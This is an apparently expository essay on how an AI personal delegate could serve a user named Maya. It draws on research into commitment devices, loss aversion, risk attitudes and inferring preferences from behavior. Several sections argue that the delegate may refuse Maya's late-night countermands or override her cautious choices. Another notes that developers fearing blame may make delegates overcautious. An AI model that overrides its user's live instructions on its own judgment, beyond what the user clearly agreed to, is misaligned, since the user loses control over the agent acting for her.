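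In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested a commitment device for phones on about 2,000 American adults. They focused on web browsers and five social media and video apps, which the average participant used for about two and a half hours a day. A randomly selected group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately.

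Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People also reported fewer signs of addiction, such as using the phone longer than they intended. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that, without any self-control problems, use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than the limits achieved, partly because using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than an hour for 32%. A delegate that assumed everyone had the average problem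 would restrict many people who hardly need it.

The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use and used its surveys to set limits that matched their ideal use, so the effect would probably be smaller if a phone maker simply added the feature. Still, most people who were able to limit their own future use did so and kept using the limits.

A study of gym members gives reason for more caution. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Someone who trusted their future self would take the unconditional $80, since they could go just as often without risking the money. But 64% chose the conditional $80 when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12, and 32% when it required 16.

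Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid $80 only if people went to the gym *less* often than each threshold. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Wanting to exercise more can't explain both choices. Many people must have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or accepted because someone offered.

Others probably overestimated their willpower. Carrera and colleagues estimated from people's predicted and actual visits that their average β was 0.55, but that they acted as if they expected it to be 0.84. Someone who makes this mistake may sign up for 12 visits, go nine times and lose the $80. The contracts to go more got people to exercise more, but by the long-run criterion, those who accepted them were worse off by about $8 to $19 on average. When the researchers told some members their past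 attendance and that members tended to overestimate their visits, fewer of them accepted.

Allcott and colleagues argue that this problem is less serious for their phone limits. People kept choosing the limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting an unfamiliar contract once, and those who used the limits more also showed other signs of wanting to cut down. Failing to keep to a limit also costs nothing, unlike failing a contract, which costs $80. A delegate should therefore treat Maya's first request to be bound as weaker evidence than her decision to keep a limit after a month of using it. If she wants to stake money on going to the gym, the delegate should show her how often she has gone in the past before it agrees.

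### Why records of behavior can mislead

A delegate that learns from Maya's past choices will mostly see choices she made in the moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why such a record can mislead even a well-meaning helper. They imagine a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, refilling it might be right.

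Their model divides a person into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. Suppose Maya opens a video app. System 2 wants to watch five videos on average. Each of these is worth 1.5 to her, against 1 for whatever else she could do with the time, so she gains 0.5 per video. After that, further videos are worth nothing to her and each one costs her the 1 she could have had elsewhere. But after every video there is a probability p that system 1 simply starts the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average it adds p / (1 − p) unwanted videos, so

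videos watched = 5 + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = 5 × 0.5 − p / (1 − p).

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | None, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, Maya watches more and benefits less, until she suddenly quits. If the app can change only moreishness, the setting that keeps her watching longest leaves her with no net benefit. When p is 2/3, she watches seven videos and her net benefit is only 0.5. She would also watch seven if the app improved so that system 2 wanted seven, but her net benefit would then be 3.5. You can't tell from the length of her session which of these two cases she is in.

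Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the problem doesn't come from greed, since it would also affect a browser plug-in that reordered content on the user's behalf. A personal delegate is in the same position. In their model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 will do once it's open. Whether Maya comes back therefore reveals more about her interests than how long she stays, though in practice people can open an app on impulse too. A delegate can't use the model to decide which system to serve, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones.

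A delegate can get better evidence by asking its user. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they *actually* wanted to read news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that could predict both for new people, based on how likely those people were to read other articles now or save them for later.

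In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one article recommendation, which matched their predicted actual preference, matched their predicted ideal preference, or was random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups whose predicted actual and ideal preferences were for different articles. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who would have preferred a random one.

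| Result | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

When people were recommended an article that fitted their ideals, they were less likely to choose it and enjoyed it less, but they felt better off and said they would pay more for the service. A delegate that learns only from clicks would miss these benefits. The result gives some support both to following people's plans and to following their choices in the moment, because the other articles did give people more enjoyment while they read. People may judge whether an article made them better off by the same standards that shaped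 their ideals, so their answers aren't an independent check on those ideals. The amounts people said they would pay are slightly better evidence because they concern the whole service, but nobody had to pay.

Ideals may also vary less from person to person than temptations do. In the first group of 898 people, the article the model picked for each person scored 6.6 points higher for actual preference, on a 100-point scale, than the article that was most popular overall. For ideal preference, the gain was only 3.2 points. A delegate that tries to serve Maya's ideals could easily end up serving what most people think they ought to read, so it should ask her what her ideals are and keep the celebrity gossip if she is happy with it.

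### Last week's instruction and tonight's countermand

A delegate that carries out Maya's choices can also work as a commitment device. Suppose that on Sunday she tells it to switch off her video app at eleven on weeknights, even if she objects. At eleven on Wednesday, she tells it to leave the app on. Another hour would be worth 100 to her now but leave her 130 worse off tomorrow, when she will be tired. On Wednesday she discounts tomorrow's loss to 0.7 × 130 = 91, so she wants the hour. On Sunday both the gain and the loss were in the future, so she discounted both and valued the hour at 0.7 × (100 − 130) = −21.

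The simplest design is for the delegate to follow the latest instruction. In a white paper described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, MIT Sloan lecturer Michael Schrage argues that most AI systems favor whoever is typing the prompt at that moment. In one of his examples, an exhausted executive tells an agent at midnight to clear a queue of decisions that deserved more thought. If Maya's delegate works this way, her Sunday instruction only holds on nights when she would have stopped anyway.

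But the delegate shouldn't always enforce Sunday's instruction, because Maya may have learned something since. If her employer has cancelled tomorrow's early meeting and she can sleep late, the harm from the extra hour might be only 60. She would have accepted that on Sunday too, so the delegate can leave the app on without having to choose between what she wanted then and what she wants now. It can look for such reasons in her calendar or ask her for one.

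If there is no new reason, the delegate can ask whether she wants to drop the limit for good, starting tomorrow. Someone who has really changed her mind about late nights will say yes and lose only one evening. If she wants to keep the limit on every night except this one, it is probably because tonight is near. The phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked the same way. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to set their limits in advance rather than when they were already watching.

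A full day may be longer than necessary. In the same experiment, some people could override a limit after waiting 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. The results compare people who had limits with people who didn't, so they don't show which delay works best. The model can't be used to choose a delay either, because it doesn't specify how long "now" lasts. Schrage proposes something similar for work, called Reflective Escrow, in which the agent holds a decision and the reasons for it until someone has reviewed them.

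The delegate should refuse Maya only if she asked to be bound. If she had only mentioned on Sunday that she wanted to watch less, a reminder would be enough. Reminders alone may help, since Read and van Leeuwen's results suggest that people who plan to eat fruit are somewhat more likely to eat it, even when they are hungry on the day. Maya should also be able to leave the arrangement. The phone app let people switch off its limits permanently, and only about 4% did, so a commitment can still be useful when people are free to end it.

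Even when Maya has asked to be bound, the delegate might misread her reason for objecting, so the rule for factual errors applies here too. If nearness is her only reason and the delegate holds to the limit, she gains 30 by her own plan's standard. If she needs the app to follow live coverage of a flood near her parents' house and the delegate refuses, she loses 270. The delegate should therefore refuse only if it is more than 90% sure that she has no such reason, since 270 / (30 + 270) = 0.9. It will rarely be that sure, so it should let her through at once if she says the matter is urgent. If she says so every Wednesday, it can show her the record on Sunday, when she decides whether to keep the limit.

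## Loss aversion as a mistake or as a taste

Maya's refusal of the coin bet is harder to judge than her late nights, because it doesn't conflict with any earlier plan. She would turn the bet down both a month ahead and on the day. The delegate has to know why she dislikes the bet before it can decide whether to accept it for her.

### The loss weight

Economists model loss aversion by measuring each outcome from a reference point and multiplying losses by a loss weight, λ (lambda). If x is the amount a person ends up with and r is the reference point, the value of x is

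x − r when x is r or more,

λ × (x − r) when x is less than r.

With a λ of 1, gains and losses count equally. Suppose Maya's λ is 2, so that losing $100 is as bad for her as winning $200 would be good. The bet gives her an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, so its value to her is

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25,

and she refuses it. She would accept if her λ were below 1.5.

Now suppose her friend offers to toss the coin three times and settle only the total.

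| Heads | Total | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wins $450 | 1/8 | 56.25 |
| 2 | Wins $200 | 3/8 | 75.00 |
| 1 | Loses $50 | 3/8 | −37.50 |
| 0 | Loses $300 | 1/8 | −75.00 |

The values add up to 18.75, so she accepts. Wins and losses partly cancel before she weighs them, so she has less loss to count twice. Losses average $150 in total when she weighs the three bets separately, but only $56.25 when she weighs them as a package.

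A delegate that copied Maya bet by bet would refuse all three bets, even though she would take them as a package. Judging each choice alone when its result will be added to others is called narrow bracketing. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, discusses a similar case from the economist Paul Samuelson and notes that people very commonly refuse a single bet but accept a long series of them.

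Grouping the bets is a form of framing, since it changes how Maya sees them but not what they pay. If all three bets are on offer, the delegate has a reason to trust her answer about the package, because only the package shows her what she could end up with. This reason doesn't apply if her friend is offering just one bet.

### Small bets and small deductibles

Maya's caution might have nothing to do with a reference point. In expected utility theory, people avoid risks because an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this can't sensibly explain caution about small bets. His argument works with Maya's numbers, if we suppose that she would refuse the coin bet however much money she had:

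- She refuses, so the $150 she might win is worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose. On average, a dollar she might win is worth at most two-thirds of a dollar she might lose.
- It follows that an extra dollar loses at least a third of its value each time she becomes $250 richer.
- If her next dollar has a value of 1, her next $250 is worth at most 250, the $250 after that at most 167, then 111, and so on. Even an unlimited prize is worth no more than 750.
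- In the other direction, a dollar gains at least half its value each time she becomes $250 poorer. Losing $600 therefore costs her at least 250 + 375 + 225 = 850.

So she would have to refuse a coin toss that might cost her $600, even if heads would make her a billionaire. Rabin's best-known example starts from a milder refusal. Someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something else must explain why people refuse the small bets. Maya's delegate therefore can't defend her refusal by saying that she needs the money, though the proof doesn't show that she is wrong to refuse.

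People pay for this kind of caution when they buy insurance. *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010) found that most home insurance customers chose low deductibles, although the extra premium was far more than they could expect to get back. Suppose Maya can lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500 by paying $100 more a year, and she has a 4% chance of making a claim. The lower deductible saves her $20 a year on average, so she pays a net $80 a year, or $2,400 over 30 years, to avoid an extra $500 bill that she could cover from her savings.

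Sydnor would have had to assume a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 100 to explain such choices only by the fact that each extra dollar becomes less valuable as a person gets wealthier. Economists often assume a coefficient of about 1, which means that an extra dollar becomes about 1% less valuable when a person's wealth grows by 1%. With a coefficient of 100, it would become 63% less valuable.

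Loss aversion doesn't easily explain these deductibles either. If Maya experiences both the premium and the repair bill as losses, λ multiplies both and makes no difference. If she treats the premium as ordinary spending and only the bill as a loss, she prefers the lower deductible only if λ is above 5. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and O'Donoghue, 2013) instead gives an important role to people overweighting the probability of a claim. An earlier version of the paper estimated loss aversion and probability weighting together and found that loss aversion played no part.

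A delegate that learns from Maya's old insurance policies might record her as loss-averse because she chose a low deductible. If she chose it because she overestimated the chance of a claim, the delegate might then refuse bets that she would accept.

### If losses really feel worse

Suppose the delegate has established that Maya gives losses extra weight. Losing $100 may in fact hurt her twice as much as winning $100 would please her. That pain would be an effect of the bet, so the delegate should count it. Alternatively, she may be making a mistake. She may expect to brood over a loss for a week when she will forget it in a few days, or she may be judging one bet in isolation when she should be judging many together. Her λ would then describe how she chooses but not how well off she will be.

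Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, add this judgment to the standard model as a number, π. It equals 1 if the extra weight on losses is a genuine preference and 0 if it is a bias. Maya's bet gains her $25 on average, and its losing half adds an extra penalty of 50 if her loss aversion is genuine. Her welfare from accepting is therefore

25 − 50π,

which is −25 or +25. Reck and Seibold leave the choice of π to whoever is judging. A delegate that isn't sure could use π as the probability that her loss aversion is genuine, and accept the bet only if that probability is below 50%.

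Sometimes the delegate can help without deciding whether loss aversion is a mistake or a taste. Suppose Maya is selling her car. A dealer offers $5,000, and a private buyer would pay $5,300, but only after several evenings of viewings that she would pay $400 to avoid. A neighbor sold the same model for $5,500 last year, so she regards anything less as a loss. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), the extra $300 counts as $600. That is more than $400, so she puts up with the viewings.

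| Sale | Worth to Maya if her loss aversion is genuine | Worth to Maya if it is a bias |
|---|---|---|
| To the dealer, with $5,500 in mind | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| To the private buyer, with $5,500 in mind | $4,700 | $4,900 |
| To the dealer, with $5,000 in mind | $5,000 | $5,000 |

While she has $5,500 in mind, which sale is better for her depends on π. But if the delegate tells her at the start that prices have fallen and cars like hers now sell for about $5,000, she can sell to the dealer without feeling a loss. She is then better off than she would be with the private sale, whichever explanation is true.

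Reck and Seibold prove a general version of this. Under fairly weak assumptions, π affects how much a change of reference point helps or harms a person, but not whether it helps or harms. Whether a price change helps or harms them, however, can depend on π.

Reck and Seibold apply the model to retirement in Germany, where many workers retire exactly at the official normal age even without a financial reason to do so. In the simple model, raising that age by a year improves welfare whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, people had been retiring too early, and the change moves them closer to the date that suits them best. If it is a preference, people compare their years of leisure with a lower standard and feel better about them. But large payments for working longer make sense only if early retirement is a mistake, and otherwise distort people's decisions. In the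 published version, Reck and Seibold (2026) report the same contrast for small increases in the retirement age.

Taken literally, the simple model implies that governments should set the retirement age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold resist this conclusion, partly because people may also have a reference point for how much they spend, and a later retirement age could then make them feel worse. A delegate could similarly make Maya delighted with any offer by convincing her that her car was worth only $1,000, but she might then give it to a cousin instead of selling it. The delegate should therefore lower her expectations only as far as the facts support.

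The delegate can also look for evidence about π. It could ask Maya how bad she expects to feel after a small loss, then ask again a week after one occurs. If she regularly overestimates the pain, her refusals are partly based on bad forecasts. The second question may remind her of a loss she had forgotten, so the delegate shouldn't ask often.

### Caution as a rational strategy

A person can be cautious without feeling losses strongly or forecasting them badly. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives an example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). A patient who values every remaining year of life equally must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten her life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The risky treatment takes away fewer years on average (1.8), but it seems reasonable to give up two years to rule out losing 18.

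The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which such caution is rational. A person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For Maya's bet, with dollars as the measure of value, this gives

−100 + r(0.5) × 250.

If r(0.5) is 0.5, she is neutral about risk, and the bet is worth its average gain of $25. If she gives more weight to bad outcomes, r(0.5) is lower. With r(p) = p², for instance, the bet is worth −$37.50 and she refuses. Buchak regards r as a person's way of pursuing goals. Two people may have the same desires and beliefs, but one prefers to secure something moderately good while the other prefers a chance of something better.

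Defenders of expected utility theory reply that rational choices must follow certain rules, which Buchak's theory breaks, and that people who maximize expected value do better in the long run. Her theory permits the Allais pattern, for example, which was associated with lower match rates in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. The dispute is unresolved, and a delegate that treats all caution as error takes a side in it.

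Buchak's theory and loss aversion both explain why Maya refuses one bet, but they make different predictions about packages of bets.

| Number of bets | Average gain | Value with λ = 2 | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | −25.00 | −37.50 |
| 3 | $75 | 18.75 | −42.19 |
| 8 | $200 | 135.94 | 3.62 |

If the delegate has only seen Maya refuse single bets, it can't tell whether she would accept three together. It would have to show her a package and ask.

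Buchak's defense also covers less than it seems to, because her theory has no reference point. It concerns where a person could end up, so describing the same results as gains or losses should make no difference. The delegate can test whether the description matters to Maya by restating the offer in terms of her total savings. With $8,000 in savings, she can either stay at $8,000 or take an even chance of ending with $7,900 or $8,150. If she accepts this version but refuses the original, she is not following the kind of strategy Buchak defends. If she refuses both, her caution looks more like a settled attitude to risk, and the delegate has less reason to overrule it.

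### Whose attitude to risk the delegate should use

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models of an AI agent. A proxy represents its user and adopts the user's attitude to risk, much as a personal assistant makes arrangements the way the employer would. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results. Its developer fixes its attitude to risk or keeps it within limits, and users choose from the tools available.

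Retirement funds are already offered as such a menu. In an example Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss would have been 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. Maya can use these figures without describing her feelings about risk, and none of the options would put all her money into one kind of asset.

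The right model for her depends on whether she values caution for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser stakes her retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins. If she was cautious only as a way to get money, she has lost nothing she cares about. But if she minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has deprived her of something she cares about, even though she is richer.

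*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* uses the same distinction to assess three norms for people who take risks for somebody else: they may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own; they must use one attitude prescribed for everybody; or they must defer to the person they are acting for. Thoma finds a good case for deference if that person values avoiding risk in itself, because avoiding risk is then one of their aims. The case is much weaker if caution is only a method of pursuing other aims. She compares such caution to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces. Someone buying for the shopper would not wrong them by taking the one on the right.

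An attitude to risk may matter more to a person than a habit with lettuces, since it can be part of their character. But as Thoma points out, a cautious person may be happy for someone acting on their behalf to take more risks. Maya's refusals can't show whether this is true of her, so the delegate has to ask both whether she would take a bet herself and whether she would want it taken for her.

When the delegate doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends choosing as the most cautious reasonable person would. In her example, a driver discovers that the rear seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to leave without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule already assumes imposing a loss is worse than denying someone a gain. A client whose adviser invests too timidly also has grounds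 for complaint.

The rule seems right for seat belts, where the loss could be a life and caution takes a few minutes. It is less convincing for a delegate's everyday purchases, where the losses are small and the missed gains add up. Even faithfully copying a user's caution can be dangerous if the delegate copies it for only one kind of loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car that speeds because its passenger is very averse to being late.

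### When a delegate can pool its choices

People seldom get to repeat a bet like Maya's, but a delegate makes many small choices with the same structure. Suppose it makes 200 purchases a year for her, and each time it can pay $3 for protection, such as a refundable ticket or parcel insurance, against a 2% chance of losing $100. The average loss is $2, but with a λ of 2 Maya counts it as $4. She thinks of the $3 as part of the price and not as a loss, so she would buy the protection every time.

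Over a year, she pays $600 to avoid losses that would average $400. Without protection, there is about an 11% chance that her losses would exceed $600. Over ten years, protection costs $6,000 and the average loss is $4,000, and the chance that her losses would exceed the cost of protection falls to about 0.1%. For someone who cares about the ten-year total, declining protection is almost certain to save money.

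Thoma makes a similar point about a rescue center that must repeatedly choose between saving one person for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving three. In a single case, many people would choose the certain rescue, and she thinks they could reasonably do so. Over 100 independent cases, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an artificial agent may be cautious if it acts for a user who faces one choice, but should be neutral about risk if it acts for a designer who controls many such choices.

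A personal delegate doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it acts for one user but makes many choices. Making many choices gives it a reason to be less cautious than Maya would be with any single purchase, but it must count only the choices it makes for her. Suppose a company's delegates accepted one coin bet for each of a million users. The users would almost certainly gain overall, by about $25 each on average, but roughly half of them would lose $100, and Maya could be one of them.

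Pooling also requires that the risks be largely independent. If one storm cancels ten of Maya's bookings, or a single flaw in the model causes a hundred bad purchases, the losses arrive together. She must also be able to afford a bad start. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that many people who would refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750 would take 100 such bets. The average gain is $125 a bet, but if Maya won only two of the first sixteen, she would be $8,500 down and have no savings left to continue. The delegate could safely pool her decisions about parcel insurance but should consider her home insurance separately, because a fire could ruin her.

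### Losses the user still feels

Pooling corrects narrow bracketing, but losses still hurt. Without protection, Maya will lose $100 about four times a year, and each time she may regret not having paid the $3, even though declining it was a good decision. If the distress of each loss is as bad for her as losing another $100, going without protection is as bad as losing $800 a year on average, and paying $600 for it is the better choice after all.

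The delegate can sometimes reduce the distress by changing her reference point. At the start of the year, it could tell her to expect about $400 in small losses and set that sum aside. If she comes to regard the $400 as already spent, a lost parcel won't feel like a loss until the fund runs out. The forecast is accurate, so the delegate isn't deceiving her. It could also report the losses once a year instead of one by one, if she agrees and can look them up at any time.

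Maya may feel less regret about a loss when she didn't make the choice herself, but blame is harder to manage. If the delegate takes a bet that she would have refused and loses, she may feel betrayed, and telling her that the bet was good on average won't necessarily help. She has a much weaker complaint if she agreed beforehand to a policy of taking such bets and saw how much she could lose.

A developer's fear of blame can also make its delegate too cautious. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma discusses the philosopher Luc Bovens's view that people may reasonably take fewer risks for others than the others would take for themselves, because they would feel responsible for a bad result. A delegate doesn't need to protect itself from guilt, but its developer may worry about lawsuits and angry customers. Because customers notice a $100 loss but seldom notice a missed gain, a developer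 that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to build delegates that buy every kind of protection at their users' expense.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent could tell the user how likely that outcome was and ask whether to keep making similar decisions. This is more informative than asking Maya to rate the result. But if the delegate asks only after losses, it will always ask when she is most upset, and her answers will gradually make it more cautious than she wants. It should ask just as often after wins, and show her the running total each time.

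## Whether behavior can show which choices are biased

Maya's refusal of the coin bet fits several explanations, and her delegate had to ask her questions to choose between them. Collecting more of her choices might not have replaced the questions, because each choice depends on both what Maya wants and how she gets from that to a decision, and the delegate can't observe either.

In computer science, inferring goals from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for their goals, apart from random errors. They can therefore account for occasional slips, but they treat a consistent bias as part of the goal because it isn't random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's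 behavior well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Any behavior fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about how people decide. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a goal R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the goal into behavior, including all the person's biases. If π stands for what the person would do in every possible situation, then

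π = p(R).

The learner knows the behavior π and has to work out the planner p and the goal R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any goal, some planner produces that behavior from that goal. One such planner produces the behavior whatever the goal is. So no record of choices, however long, can rule out any goal.

At least four pairs explain why Maya takes $100 now over $110 in a month.

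| What Maya wants | How she decides | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Money soon, even if she gets less | She weighs the options correctly | Taking the $100 |
| More money, even if she has to wait a month | She gives extra weight to whatever is immediate | Waiting for the $110 |
| To do exactly what she does | She pursues this goal perfectly | Whatever she would have done |
| To be as badly off as possible | She always picks the worst option for her goal | Refusing both payments |

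Observing more choices can rule out particular pairs. If Maya would wait when choosing a year ahead, steady impatience can't be the explanation. But the learner could instead infer that she likes being paid on the day she is asked, which fits both choices. The proof covers a learner that can predict her choices perfectly in every situation, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

The possible harm is large. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the learner does for the person, there is some goal by which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

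### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

The last two rows of the table look absurd, and a scientist would normally reject them in favor of a simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

- An explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself.
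- "She wants to do exactly what she does" needs only that description and a few extra lines, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.
- A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. These details make the realistic explanation longer.
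- Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

The third step is a conjecture, which the paper supports by pointing to how much detail human biases involve. The argument also requires a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest name, though only if they already knew that explanation. Preferring explanations that a computer can run quickly doesn't solve the problem either.

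Economists face a related difficulty even when they assume that people are perfectly rational, according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a person can be in two situations, with two options in each, an economist can observe only how often the person picks the first option in each situation. Those two numbers are too few to determine the person's patience, values and beliefs about what each option leads to, which Rawat and Rust count as 11 numbers.

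Economists therefore fix some of these numbers in advance, often by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. Sometimes they assume the goal instead and infer the beliefs. One team assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, and inferred what the players believed about their serves. Rawat and Rust warn that a model that assumes the wrong values can fit past behavior perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

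### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumption" to mean a belief that no one can deduce from behavior alone, about what people are likely to want or what counts as deciding reasonably. Examples are "Maya would rather have more money than less" and "Maya's plans show what she wants better than her choices on the day". Bernheim and Rangel's welfare-relevant choices also depend on such assumptions, since someone has to decide which choices to set aside.

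People often agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. When psychologists asked people about the Allais pattern, the respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their own values. So the delegate can't determine which of Maya's choices are biased just by asking her whether she was being rational.

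Learning from behavior can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. The assumption that drivers choose sensible routes was evidently good enough. But a developer who claims that a delegate learned a user's preferences "from data alone" has made normative assumptions without stating them.

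A delegate built on a language model starts with many such assumptions, because people often explain one another's behavior in the text it was trained on. It is therefore unlikely to infer that Maya wants to be poor. But it may misjudge a user whose aims or culture differ from those of the people who wrote that text.

### Inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together

Evans and colleagues made their assumptions explicit. They simulated a person walking across a grid to get lunch at a vegetarian cafe, a donut store or a noodle shop. Their program used the person's route to calculate the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places were open, and susceptibility to nearby temptations.

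On one route, the walker heads for the cafe but goes into the donut store on the way. This makes sense if the cafe seems better from a distance and the donuts seem better from the doorway. On another route, the walker reaches the cafe by a long detour that avoids the donut store, as someone might if they expected to give in to temptation. But the detour also passes the noodle shop, which is closed. The walker may have set out for noodles without knowing the shop was closed, then settled for the cafe.

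In the main test, the walker went to the donut store twice and took the detour to the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, while a version that ignored temptation inferred that the walker preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe.

People evidently don't just count how often someone chooses each option. But 54% is close to an even split, and with so few judges the difference could be chance. Evans and colleagues also had to use human judgment as their standard, so the agreement suggests only that some of the program's assumptions about temptation are common ones.

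In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases, instead of choosing the possible biases in advance as earlier researchers had. They simulated people moving around small mazes with rewards and penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks. The network had to work out both how they planned and what they wanted.

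Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the network needed some starting assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way in similar mazes. They also assumed either that people plan nearly optimally or that the network is given their goals in some of the mazes. They scored each method by calculating how much of the available reward someone would collect if they pursued the goals it inferred.

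| What the method assumed about people | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| They plan optimally | 67.0% |
| They plan optimally apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| They plan alike in every maze, and some of their goals are known | 89.5% |
| They plan alike in every maze, and nearly optimally | 86.4% |
| They plan alike in every maze | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming there were none, but only with the extra assumption. The version without that assumption predicted behavior best, but the goals it inferred were almost useless. When the simulated person planned optimally, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that assumed nearly optimal planning. A developer who selected a delegate by its match rate would therefore have picked the version that was worst at inferring the user's goals.

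The networks also planned imprecisely. For people who planned optimally, replacing the networks with an exact formula for their planning raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss from imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks could reduce it.

### When mistakes are informative

A bias can also reveal what a person wants, if the program learning from their behavior accounts for the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, gave a program the correct description of each bias, and measured how much it could learn about their goals.

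In one test, a driver had to merge between two other cars. Drivers who planned far ahead all did much the same thing, however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. The behavior of the most far-sighted drivers conveyed almost no information about which of four possible goals they had, while the behavior of the most short-sighted drivers conveyed about half the information needed to identify their goal.

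Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If Maya always orders the lunch she likes better, ten soups in a row show that she prefers soup to sandwiches but not by how much. If she mistakenly orders the sandwich more often when she likes the two almost equally, eight soups and two sandwiches suggest that her preference is fairly weak.

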